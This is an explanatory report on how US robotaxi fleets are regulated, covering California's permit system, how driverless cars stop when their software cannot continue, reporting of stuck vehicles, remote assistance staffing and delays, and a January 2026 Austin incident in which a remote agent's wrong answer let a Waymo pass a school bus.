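# Remote assistance and first-responder stop requirements for US robotaxis

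## How robotaxi fleets work and who regulates them

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire, driven by software with no human driver on board. Passengers order one through a phone app, as with Uber. Most of the robotaxis on American streets in late 2026 belong to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo fits ordinary cars with sensors and computers. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds its own vehicle, a four-seat shuttle with no steering wheel or driver's seat.

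A police officer can tell a taxi driver to move, but to get a robotaxi moved, the officer has to go through the vehicle itself, an employee who may be in another state, or the company. How well that works depends on how the driving system is built, how many vehicles share it, and which government agency can give the company orders.

### The driving system and its limits

SAE International, the engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving under California law. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, so nobody needs to be in the driver's seat under those conditions. At Level 5, it could drive anywhere a competent human could. Robotaxis operate at Level 4. Drive Pilot,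 the Mercedes-Benz system that the California DMV (2023) approved for certain highways, operates at Level 3, so a police officer who stops a Mercedes using it will find someone in the driver's seat.

The *Order to Adopt*, the legal text of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV) current rules, defines an "automated driving system" as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, planning maneuvers, and signaling or sounding the horn. It excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destination, which leaves room for a person elsewhere to give a car a new destination, or send it away from a street, without controlling its steering or brakes.

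A robotaxi is designed to drive only on certain roads, at certain speeds, in certain weather and at certain hours. These conditions are its "operational design domain". The permit lists of the California DMV (2026) show how narrow a domain can be. Nuro may deploy its vehicles in two counties south of San Francisco at 25 to 35 miles per hour, in light rain and up to moderate fog. WeRide may test without a driver in San Jose and Santa Clara, but only in daytime. The Mercedes permit excludes flooded highways, heavy smoke and snowstorms. When a car with nobody at the wheel reaches the edge of its domain, or something in it breaks, the system has to bring it to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition".

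### One system, many cars

One company writes the driving software, maintains the maps, runs the dispatch system and staffs the remote support center for all the cars in a robotaxi fleet. Its engineers can correct an error in every car with one update, but a new error or a failed communications link can also cause trouble in many places at once. Human taxi drivers, by contrast, make their mistakes separately.

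SB 1246, a bill by California state senator Dave Cortese, would require a company to alert local authorities to any "fleetwide emergency". The bill's June text applied that term to any event that affects, or could affect, multiple vehicles running on the same software, communications, navigation or operational system, regardless of location (California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, *SB 1246*, 2026). The committee's analysts thought this too broad because a fault in a handful of cars would qualify, and emergency dispatchers might be overwhelmed by notices about minor incidents. They have a point about the threshold, but the bill is right to define these emergencies by the systems the cars share rather than by their location.

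Remote staff are part of that shared system and often help the cars. Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026, or about once every 200 miles, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), a newsletter analysis of state data. The rate per mile was the same in the previous quarter, which suggests that a fleet driving twice as far will need roughly twice as much help until the software improves.

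### Who operates now

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and intends to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, paid for partly from $5 billion of new debt, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) mentions an intermediate goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Reaching that goal would have meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks, so it is best treated as an ambition.

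The company operates in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), but it says little about how many cars it keeps in each. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's September estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and a few dozen in a new market such as Denver. If those estimates are roughly right, about half the fleet works in California, which is one reason the state's rules matter so much to the industry.

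Hubbard reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter, nearly half of them without a rider. A firefighter who walks up to a stalled Waymo may therefore find no passenger to ask what happened.

Tesla has the second-largest fleet. It started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a human supervisor, and by early December 2026 it had more than 1,300, most of them in Texas and Florida. The December figure, cited in Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies on public and crowd-sourced data, so it is less reliable than a company's own count would be. The fleet includes the standard Model Y and the Cybercab, a two-seater without pedals or a steering wheel. Tesla has not made clear whether its 10 million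 autonomous miles include trips with a supervisor aboard. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week, but that Waymo still drove about seven times as many miles per week nationally.

Zoox is smaller and does not publish its fleet size. In late November, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) described a paid service in Las Vegas, an early-rider program in San Francisco, and rides in Los Angeles for employees and their families and friends. Its shuttles also drive in Austin and Miami. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that was once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, has closed.

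### Three agencies

More than one agency regulates robotaxis. In California, three agencies divide the work, and each has its own way to stop a company from operating.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards for cars and can make a manufacturer recall a car that has a safety defect. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means new software for the whole fleet. NHTSA does not license taxi services, but its standards can still delay one. The standards were written for cars with a human driver and ordinary controls, so Zoox, whose robotaxis have no steering wheel, needed an exemption before it could charge for rides. It received one on July 30, 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*), covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years (Inland News Today, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for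 rides in Las Vegas*). Waymo did not need this exemption because its converted cars kept their steering wheels and brake pedals. By the time NHTSA granted the exemption, it had already proposed to stop requiring those controls in driverless cars.

States decide which vehicles may drive on their roads. In California, a 2012 law gives that job to the DMV. A company needs the DMV's permission to operate an autonomous vehicle on a public road, and the DMV can withdraw that permission. Until April 2026, the DMV's main enforcement tool was suspension. It can now also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or driving weather when public safety requires it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

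The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service. State law treats a robotaxi company as a "charter-party carrier", like a limousine firm, and the CPUC decides whether the company may carry passengers in its driverless cars and whether it may charge them. The CPUC requires a passenger safety plan and quarterly trip data. It does not regulate companies that deliver only goods. Cities do not issue their own operating permits.

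These boundaries are less clear in practice, and none of the three agencies has staff at the scene of an incident. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine might have a defect, which is NHTSA's responsibility. The company might also have broken the terms of its DMV permit, and if a passenger was inside, the incident concerns the CPUC too.

### From test driver to paying passenger

A company that wants to sell driverless rides in California must get permits in a fixed order. It first tests with a trained driver in the seat, then with the seat empty, and only then can it apply to the DMV for a deployment permit, which lets it operate outside a testing program. The CPUC issues separate permits for carrying passengers. According to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a company with a DMV testing permit can apply to join a pilot program and carry passengers for free,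 but to charge fares it needs deployment permits from both the DMV and the CPUC. When the California DMV (2021) issued deployment permits to Waymo and Cruise, it noted that commercial passenger service would also require CPUC approval.

| Permit | Agency | What it allows | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Test drives with a trained driver in the seat | 26 companies, including Tesla, Waymo and Zoox (October 2026) |
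| Driverless testing | DMV | Test drives with the driver's seat empty | AutoMo, Nuro, Tensor, Waymo, WeRide, Zoox (November 2026) |
| Deployment | DMV | Operation outside a testing program | Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo, Zoox (November 2026) |
| Pilot | CPUC | Passengers in test vehicles, without fares | Several companies, with or without a driver |
| Driverless deployment | CPUC | Fares for driverless rides | Waymo only (July 2026) |

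The 2026 rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles. That is easy for a company of any size to meet. At its third-quarter pace, Waymo's California fleet covers the distance in under four hours. The safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, is more demanding. For driverless vehicles, it must also cover remote operations, including the average and maximum delay on the link between the car and the remote assistant.

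Tesla is still in the first row of the table and may test in California only with a driver in the seat. This largely explains why its driverless business developed in Texas and Florida, where companies face fewer restrictions. The Assembly committee counted three holders of DMV deployment permits in July, and Zoox had become the fourth by November. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* table is older and lists Zoox for pilot service only.

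Permission to operate in one place does not cover others. Waymo filed with the CPUC in January 2026 and supplemented the filing in May, and the CPUC (2026) approved it on August 14. Hubbard links that approval to Waymo's expansion from five counties to 18, including Sacramento and San Diego.

### What "stopping" a robotaxi can mean

People use the word for quite different events, and a power that works for one of them can be useless for another.

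In the simplest case, the vehicle stops itself when its system detects a fault or a situation it cannot handle. Engineers regard this as the safe outcome, and it usually is for the people in the car, but it may not be for those behind it. A car in its minimal risk condition can still block the entrance to a fire station. Senator Cortese, arguing for his bill, complained that stalled vehicles "interfere with first responders and other emergency operations".

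A person can also stop a single vehicle. A remote assistant can alert the driving system that it needs to stop safely. An officer beside the car can speak to the company over a two-way voice link or use a manual override to take control and move the car. The 2026 rules require the company to answer the voice link within 30 seconds.

Clearing an area requires robotaxis to keep moving. Under the California rules, an emergency official can send the company an electronic message that marks out a zone, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The official does not need to know which cars are nearby, or how many.

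Regulators act on a whole fleet or on one of its activities, such as driving on freeways or in heavy rain. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit it issues, the CPUC can suspend its own permit, and NHTSA can press for a recall. These measures can keep thousands of cars off the road for months, but they don't help a fire captain get a car off a hose during a fire.

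## Stopping in place when the software cannot continue

When a robotaxi cannot continue its trip, its software brings it to a minimal risk condition. SAE International's standard J3016 defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip "cannot or should not be continued". The California DMV adopted nearly the same wording in section 227.02 of its 2026 rules. The definition does not limit how much risk may remain or specify where the car should stop, so a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane can qualify.

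### What makes a robotaxi stop

The process starts with a "fallback", the response to a system failure or to leaving the operational design domain. The DMV's definition of failure includes any malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that keeps the software from driving reliably, even if the software can still drive. A remote assistant can also start the process.

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 possible triggers for such a stop. The paper covers privately owned cars, mostly under European rules, but most of the list applies to robotaxis too. Some triggers are faults in the car, such as a failed sensor, a software error or a loss of power. Many others come from outside the car, so a robotaxi in perfect working order can still stop in traffic. These include flash ice, fog, faded lane markings, roadworks with unusual signals, and another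 driver breaking the rules.

A remote driver who is steering a robotaxi loses control of it if the radio link fails. If a remote assistant only gives advice, the car can keep driving without the link, but it can't get help with a situation its software can't handle.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a more awkward case, in which a remote operator guides a car through a construction site outside its design domain. If the link fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car properly, and the driving software is in conditions its designers did not plan for. The car could hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. The researchers propose allowing remote operation only where the car could still make a proper fallback stop unaided. They note that operators currently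 choose these places mainly by network performance, which nobody can guarantee. The proposal seems right in principle, though they demonstrate it only on a worked example.

### Stopping in the lane, pulling over or driving on

Once the fallback begins, the car can stop in its lane, pull over, or keep going until it reaches a better place to stop. The choice depends partly on which systems still work. A car that can no longer detect traffic to its right can't safely move into the lane on that side and may have to stop where it is. A car that has lost only its backup power supply can probably drive to a quiet side street. In thick fog, a car might creep to the curb, but it would then be moving in conditions outside its design domain.

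To minimize risk, the system has to observe its surroundings and compare the dangers of its available paths. Brettin and colleagues do not count braking without doing so as a minimal risk maneuver, even if the outcome is safe. J3016 gives a stop in the lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which it treats as separate from reaching a minimal risk condition. The DMV did not adopt that distinction in its own definitions.

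Stopping in a traffic lane is especially dangerous on a highway, where a car that hits the stopped vehicle at 65 miles per hour carries nearly seven times the energy it would at 25. Kröger and Brettin think the remote operator should try to get the stopped car moving again or onto the shoulder, but they warn that the link could drop during the move, a faulty car could swerve into the next lane, and drivers who expected the car to stay put could be surprised. Once the car is on the shoulder, leaving it there may be safer than sending it back into fast traffic, even if it is working again.

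On city streets, speeds are lower and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles, so the operator has more time. Pulling over is still usually better than staying in the lane, but in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it while moving to the side of the road. If several cars in a fleet stop at once, there may not be enough curb space for all of them.

### What ends the stop

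Before the car can leave, a person or a system has to determine why it stopped and whether the cause is gone. If the cause is gone, the car can rejoin traffic. Otherwise, a person has to drive or tow it away, or a remote operator may let it drive slowly to a better spot.

European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to take part. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a car that the software can't move. Beyond that, Kröger and Brettin found no detailed specifications for leaving a minimal risk condition in EU, German, Swiss or US federal rules, or in the main safety standards.

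That is a serious omission, because the decision is hard. The operator may be looking after several vehicles and may have had little to do until the alarm came. Much of what the operator knows about the scene comes from the stopped car's own sensors, which may be the reason it stopped.

### What California requires companies to disclose

California largely lets companies decide what their vehicles do when the software cannot continue, but requires them to explain the procedure. Section 228.08 of the California DMV rules lists what a company must submit to get a deployment permit, and several items concern this procedure.

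The company must identify the conditions in which its cars cannot drive reliably and describe how the system responds to them and to being outside its design domain. This includes how the system recognizes weather bad enough to require a stop. For driverless cars, the company must continuously monitor the vehicle and the communication link, with a redundant network, and describe what the car can do if the link fails. It must also describe how it will deal with a car that has reached a minimal risk condition and which staff are responsible for what, regardless of whether the software, a remote worker, a network failure or a broken part caused the stop.

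The most important item for other road users requires the company to describe how the car comes to a controlled stop when a failure would endanger people. The description must include how the car moves a safe distance from the active travel lanes "to the extent practicable".

Some exception of this kind is unavoidable, because a car that cannot steer cannot pull over, and a rule without exceptions might encourage companies to program cars to move when they should stay still. But section 228.08 does not define "practicable", limit how long a car may stand in a lane, or set a share of stops that must end at the curb. It also requires companies to describe a capability in their applications, so stopping in a lane does not necessarily break the rule. The DMV instead has leverage because a company representative signs the plans under penalty of perjury, and because it can suspend or restrict a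 permit immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information.

The section requires the company to certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their design domain, but it also lists continuing to a safe location among the acceptable responses when a car is outside that domain. The sensible reading is that a short drive to safety counts as part of the fallback, though the text does not state this explicitly.

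Much of this was new in 2026. California's 2018 DMV rules already included the phrase "to the extent practicable", but they required less information about what happens when a car is in trouble.

| Subject | 2018 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk condition | A "low-risk operating condition" | A "stable, stopped condition" |
| What brings it about | The car, automatically, after a system failure or when a human driver fails to take over | The driving system or a vehicle user, after a failure or on leaving the design domain |
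| Stop after a dangerous failure | A "complete stop" | A "controlled stop" |
| Leaving the travel lanes | "To the extent practicable" | The same phrase, but for "active" lanes |
| Communication link | A link to the remote operator, "if any" | A redundant network, continuous monitoring and a plan for losing the link |

The current definition requires a stop, which the 2018 definition did not, but it aims only to reduce the risk of a crash, whereas the 2018 definition called for low risk. Separately, the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) explains that, under state law, a car that nobody inside can take over must be able to come to a complete stop if its technology fails.

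### Why a stopped car may not be safe

Engineers distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. A car in a minimal risk condition has reached the least dangerous position available to it, but that position may still be dangerous. Brettin and colleagues therefore avoid the term "safe condition".

Stopping removes the danger from the car's own motion, but it also leaves the car unable to get out of the way. This matters most on a freeway or on railroad tracks. The definition covers only crashes, so a robotaxi can satisfy it while blocking a fire engine from leaving its station. Stalled robotaxis have delayed emergency crews in San Francisco.

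Stopping carries its own risk. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection in city traffic and immediately brakes to a standstill with a human driver behind it. The collision rate was high and depended strongly on how quickly the following driver reacted. At 30 miles per hour, a driver who takes one second to react travels 44 feet before braking. Even when the following driver reacted instantly and both vehicles braked as hard as possible, one combination of vehicles still collided from 63 starting positions, presumably because the car in front could brake harder. Gentler braking by the front car reduced the collision rate, but the simulation covered only rear-end collisions, so it could not show whether a car braking gently would hit something ahead of it.

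These results depend on assumptions about how people drive, and a robotaxi with working software doesn't need to brake hard just because its link has dropped. Still, the results are good evidence against making an emergency stop the default response to every fault. The DMV collects some relevant data by requiring test fleets to report braking that exceeds about half the force of gravity, lasts at least half a second and reduces speed by at least a set amount. But the requirement applies only on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, so fleets don't have to report a sudden stop on a 25-mile-per-hour city street.

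There is less evidence about what happens after the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin studied five triggers with "scenario trees", which use a series of yes-or-no questions to trace an event to different outcomes. Up to eight knowledgeable participants built the trees in two brainstorming sessions. In most of the cases they examined, the car could begin its maneuver safely and reach a minimal risk condition. In some, it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or its own design limits. Many of the paths ended with the car returning to traffic for a while, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, because staying stopped was riskier. The method is useful for finding problems, but it can't show how often they would occur because the questions had no probabilities attached.

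Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive in places where its fallback would leave it in unacceptable danger, even if it can normally drive there without trouble. For a robotaxi company, this might exclude a long bridge without a shoulder. Taken literally, the rule would also exclude many ordinary streets with no free curb space, which seems excessive if stops are rare and short. Gyllenhammar and colleagues had earlier proposed a better test, which Kröger and Brettin summarize. It accounts for how often cars perform fallback maneuvers, how risky the stopping position is and how readily the stops are resolved. A company could then justify using the bridge by showing that its cars hardly ever stop there and that it can clear them quickly.

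### Counting the cars that get stuck

Applying that test requires data, and until 2026 California did not require companies to report stuck cars to the DMV. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* says the department began receiving reports of autonomous vehicles stopped on public roads as driverless operation increased in 2021 and 2022. In December 2022, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into Cruise that covered such events. The DMV responded by adding "vehicle immobilization" to the events companies must report.

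The current definition covers a car that is operating without a driver, has stopped in an active travel lane of a public road, and cannot continue driving. It applies only if someone must retrieve the car, or if a person at the scene or a remote driver must drive it. The first draft of 2025 referred more loosely to "manual intervention". After comments from the public and the industry, the California DMV limited the definition to driverless operation and specified who had to do the driving, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

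A car that stops at the curb does not count as immobilized, and on the natural reading, neither does one that blocks a lane for ten minutes until a remote assistant gives it a new path. The second exclusion is less clear because the reporting form lists a remote assistant's command as one way the car may have left the lane. Excluding these stops could lower the count substantially. When the California DMV proposed the rule, it noted that contact with a remote assistant resolves many of them without anyone having to fetch the car. A low immobilization count would therefore show that a company seldom has to send someone out, but not that its cars seldom block traffic.

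For each immobilization, the company must report:

- the date, time, coordinates and vehicle identification number
- the speed limit of the road
- how many minutes the car stood before a person at the scene or a remote driver drove it
- what the company tried first, and how the car finally left the lane
- whether it blocked an active emergency vehicle or a police or fire station
- whether it interfered with the scene of an active emergency
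- whether it stopped on rail tracks
- whether other immobilized cars from the same company were blocking a lane within 50 meters at the same time

With these details and the mileage reports that companies must also file, an analyst could estimate how often cars get stuck, how dangerous the locations are and how long the cars stay there. The 50-meter question is less helpful for a fleetwide failure, because cars could be stuck at dozens of separate intersections without a single "yes" on the form. Anyone who combined the reports could still see the pattern from the times and coordinates.

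Companies with driverless test fleets report monthly, and those with deployed fleets report quarterly. The DMV updated its rules on April 28, 2026 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026), so the first full quarter for deployed fleets is July to September.

The list has no question about why the car got stuck. To find out why an empty robotaxi was stuck on a railroad crossing, the DMV would have to send the company a separate request for information. By contrast, when a system failure forces a test driver to take over, the company must describe the cause in language a non-technical person can understand.

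## What remote assistants can and cannot do

Companies said little publicly about how remote assistants get stuck cars moving again until February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven of them 14 questions about the work. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026) all replied. Their letters are the most detailed public account of remote assistance so far, although every company withheld some information.

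### One request from start to finish

When a car encounters a situation that is ambiguous to its software, such as an unusual road closure, the software contacts a remote assistance center. The system there assigns the request to an available agent trained for that kind of question. According to Waymo's letter, the software may request help as a precaution, even when it could confidently proceed. The software stays in control of the car while it waits. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases, the software resolves the question before an agent answers.

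When a car requests help, a remote agent looks at camera views and a map, then answers the car's question or suggests a path around the obstacle. Some requests only require the agent to check whether the car is empty or clean. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", including network delay and the time the agent takes to look and respond. The agent then returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car.

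The software checks a remote agent's advice against what the car's sensors detect before acting on it. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car reversed to make room, the agent proposed merging back into traffic, and the car did so.

When a Motional car needs remote help, it comes to a safe stop and sends its plan with the request. The remote agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and Motional may send someone to it.

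The help that cars need changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026, the figure was about 6%, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

Waymo also has an Event Response Team of senior remote agents who respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, and arrange towing. After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until police arrived, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The student reported minor injuries.

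### Remote assistance and remote driving

The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes remote assistants, who give a car information, advice or new goals, from remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving task in real time. A short delay matters much more to a remote driver. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels 11 feet in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver who sees the road that late is steering from an outdated picture. A stopped car that needs a remote assistant to tell it whether a lane is closed can usually wait another second. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that research suggests a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance in research or federal standards.

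Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff normally advise the car or send it brief commands, such as to creep forward or back, unlock its doors, restart a system or change its destination. If nothing else works, they can take direct control when the car is going no faster than 2 miles per hour, and then drive it at up to 10. Even at 10 miles per hour, a car travels about four feet during a 300-millisecond delay, which matters if a pedestrian is standing beside it. Tesla says remote driving lets it move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. This is an advantage if the car is blocking a fire engine.

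Aurora, May Mobility and Motional said that their remote staff cannot drive the vehicles, and Nuro said that its staff do not drive them directly. Waymo also said it had not used remote driving, but it has built a tool to move a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move a short distance at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. It's unclear whether this would count as remote driving in California. The state's definition includes real-time steering and acceleration, and an agent who sets a car moving at a chosen angle comes close to doing both.

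### How many assistants there are, and where they work

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, including the Event Response Team, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). Its fleet then had about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 for each agent, though some would have been parked. May Mobility said only that it employed "a relatively small number" of agents. Aurora and Tesla named the cities where their agents work but did not say how many they had.

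Waymo can work with so few agents because the agents wait for requests instead of watching cars. By Hubbard's count, Waymo's staff helped about 73 stopped cars an hour in California. A few dozen people could handle that load comfortably if most sessions were short, but not if hundreds of cars needed help at once, as happened during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars receive help. May Mobility argued that the figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo argued that the number of requests reveals little about its system because the software resolves most of them itself. Both have a point, but the rate also indicates how many cars might get stuck if they lost contact with the remote center. Waymo also said that better software had materially reduced its requests per mile. Hubbard's figures show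 no such fall, but they cover only stopped cars over two quarters.

The companies were more open about where their staff work and how long a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote center. Some of the signal delays below come from the companies' later correspondence with Markey's staff.

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given |
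| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 from car to agent; 80 from agent to car |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 for US centers; 250 for centers abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |

Waymo's centers in the Philippines, where about half its agents work, have caused the most controversy. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo disclosed that it had staff there. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reported that Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, had raised concerns. Markey's office noted that Florida was then the only state that required remote operators to be in the United States.

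Markey's report objects that distance adds delay, that foreign centers may not be subject to American cybersecurity and data-protection rules, and that the agents hold Philippine driver's licenses instead of American ones. Waymo replied that network quality matters more than distance. It also said it checks every agent's driving and criminal records, tests them for drugs, and gives the more complex tasks only to staff in the United States.

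The argument about delay is weak, because an extra 100 milliseconds hardly matters when the agent takes seconds to respond. Markey's point about licenses is stronger, because some requests depend on American traffic law and a Philippine license is poor evidence that someone knows it. Still, a license is a crude measure of that knowledge. Waymo could train and test its agents on the rules they need, and Motional employs a few agents who cannot get a license because of a physical disability. Error rates for each center would be better evidence than anything either side has offered.

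### California's rules for remote staff

Section 227.38 of the California DMV's rules covers remote drivers, and section 227.40 covers remote assistants. Both sections are in the testing rules, and the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to deployed fleets. The requirements are much stricter for remote drivers.

| Subject | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit | No individual permit | Individual Remote Driver Permit |
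| Driver's license | Valid license | Valid license for the previous three years |
| Driving record | No standard | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash with an injury or death, and no drunk or drugged driving conviction in ten years |
| Fatigue | No specific rule | Company must describe the risk and how it will reduce it |
| Location | No rule | In the United States from July 2028 |

Both groups must learn about the driving system, the tools they will use, and when to pass a problem to someone else. The company must test them and certify each person for each type of request or driving task. It must also explain to the DMV how it decides the number of assistants to have available, but the rules set no minimum number and no ratio of assistants to cars.

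Section 227.40 requires the company to record which jurisdiction issued an assistant's license but does not specify which country must issue it, so a Philippine license appears to qualify.

The lack of a fatigue rule for assistants is harder to defend. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility's shifts last under eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. A tired assistant can give a wrong answer without touching a steering control, so the DMV should at least ask companies how they manage the risk.

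Remote assistants must also be able to immobilize a car, bring it to a controlled stop in its current path, and keep it there without further action by the driving software. This requirement seems to conflict with the companies' description of their assistants as advisers whose suggestions the software can reject. Presumably, the software may reject advice to move but must obey an instruction to stop. A mistaken stop is usually less dangerous than a mistaken move, although the car may block a lane. During a traffic stop, assistants must follow the officer's commands and may not move the car until the officer tells them to do so.

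Remote assistance depends on contact between the center and the car, so section 228.08(b) requires continuous monitoring and a redundant network. The link must allow the car to request and receive help and to report its location and status. Companies must specify what data they monitor and give the DMV photographs of the screens and controls their staff use. The section calls for a "system and process", so software that alerts staff to a problem should be enough, without a person watching each car.

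SB 1246, which became law on September 30, 2026 and takes effect on July 1, 2028, tightens the state's rules for remote drivers. It requires them to work in the United States and hold a license valid for driving the same class of vehicle in California. It also requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions that could run at once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary, *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), lists the law's other duties, most of which concern emergencies and crews at the scene.

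An earlier version of the bill would have required remote assistants as well as remote drivers to work in the United States and hold California licenses, with one remote worker for every five robotaxis. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to putting the same requirements on two very different jobs. In June 2026, analysts for the Assembly Committee on Transportation similarly argued that assistants should not need an American license because they do not perform the driving task. They added that people must live in California to get a California license, so the requirement would have kept Americans in other states out of these jobs.

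SEIU, the union that sponsored the bill, argued that the new remote jobs should be in the United States because robotaxis replace American drivers, an argument that does not depend on safety. The final law's location rule covers only remote drivers, so it does not affect Waymo's Philippine centers. The rule may change little, since Tesla's remote staff and the Waymo agents who can use the shoulder tool already work in the United States.

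The analysts also advised dropping the ratio, even though they cited research that seemed to support it. Bogg and Birrell found that one person could best supervise five to seven automated vehicles. Supervisors' awareness and decisions were best with five, and they could manage up to nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and intervene unnecessarily. At one agent for every five cars, Waymo would have needed 600 agents on duty in February if its whole fleet had been driving. But the study covered only the task of watching vehicles, which Waymo's agents do not do, so it can't show that 43 cars per agent is too many.

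### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance a prompt that read, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

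The agent's answer very likely led the car past the bus, because the car had stopped correctly and moved only after the agent answered. But the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and in its preliminary account it does not explain what the agent saw or why the agent gave that answer. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

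The agent made a mistake, but the software also could not tell for itself that it was facing a school bus with active signals, and Waymo had designed it so that one person's answer could send the car on its way. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported that Waymo had already recalled its software over similar incidents, and that NHTSA opened another investigation in November 2026 because they continued. Human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four before the agent replied and one behind the Waymo. This traffic may have made the scene look ordinary at a brief glance, though there is no direct evidence of this.

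In his report, Markey asked whether the agent lacked an American license or received outdated information because of a slow connection. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff abroad does not explain this error. A slow connection is an unlikely cause. The bus was stopped with its stop arms out the whole time, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown the same thing.

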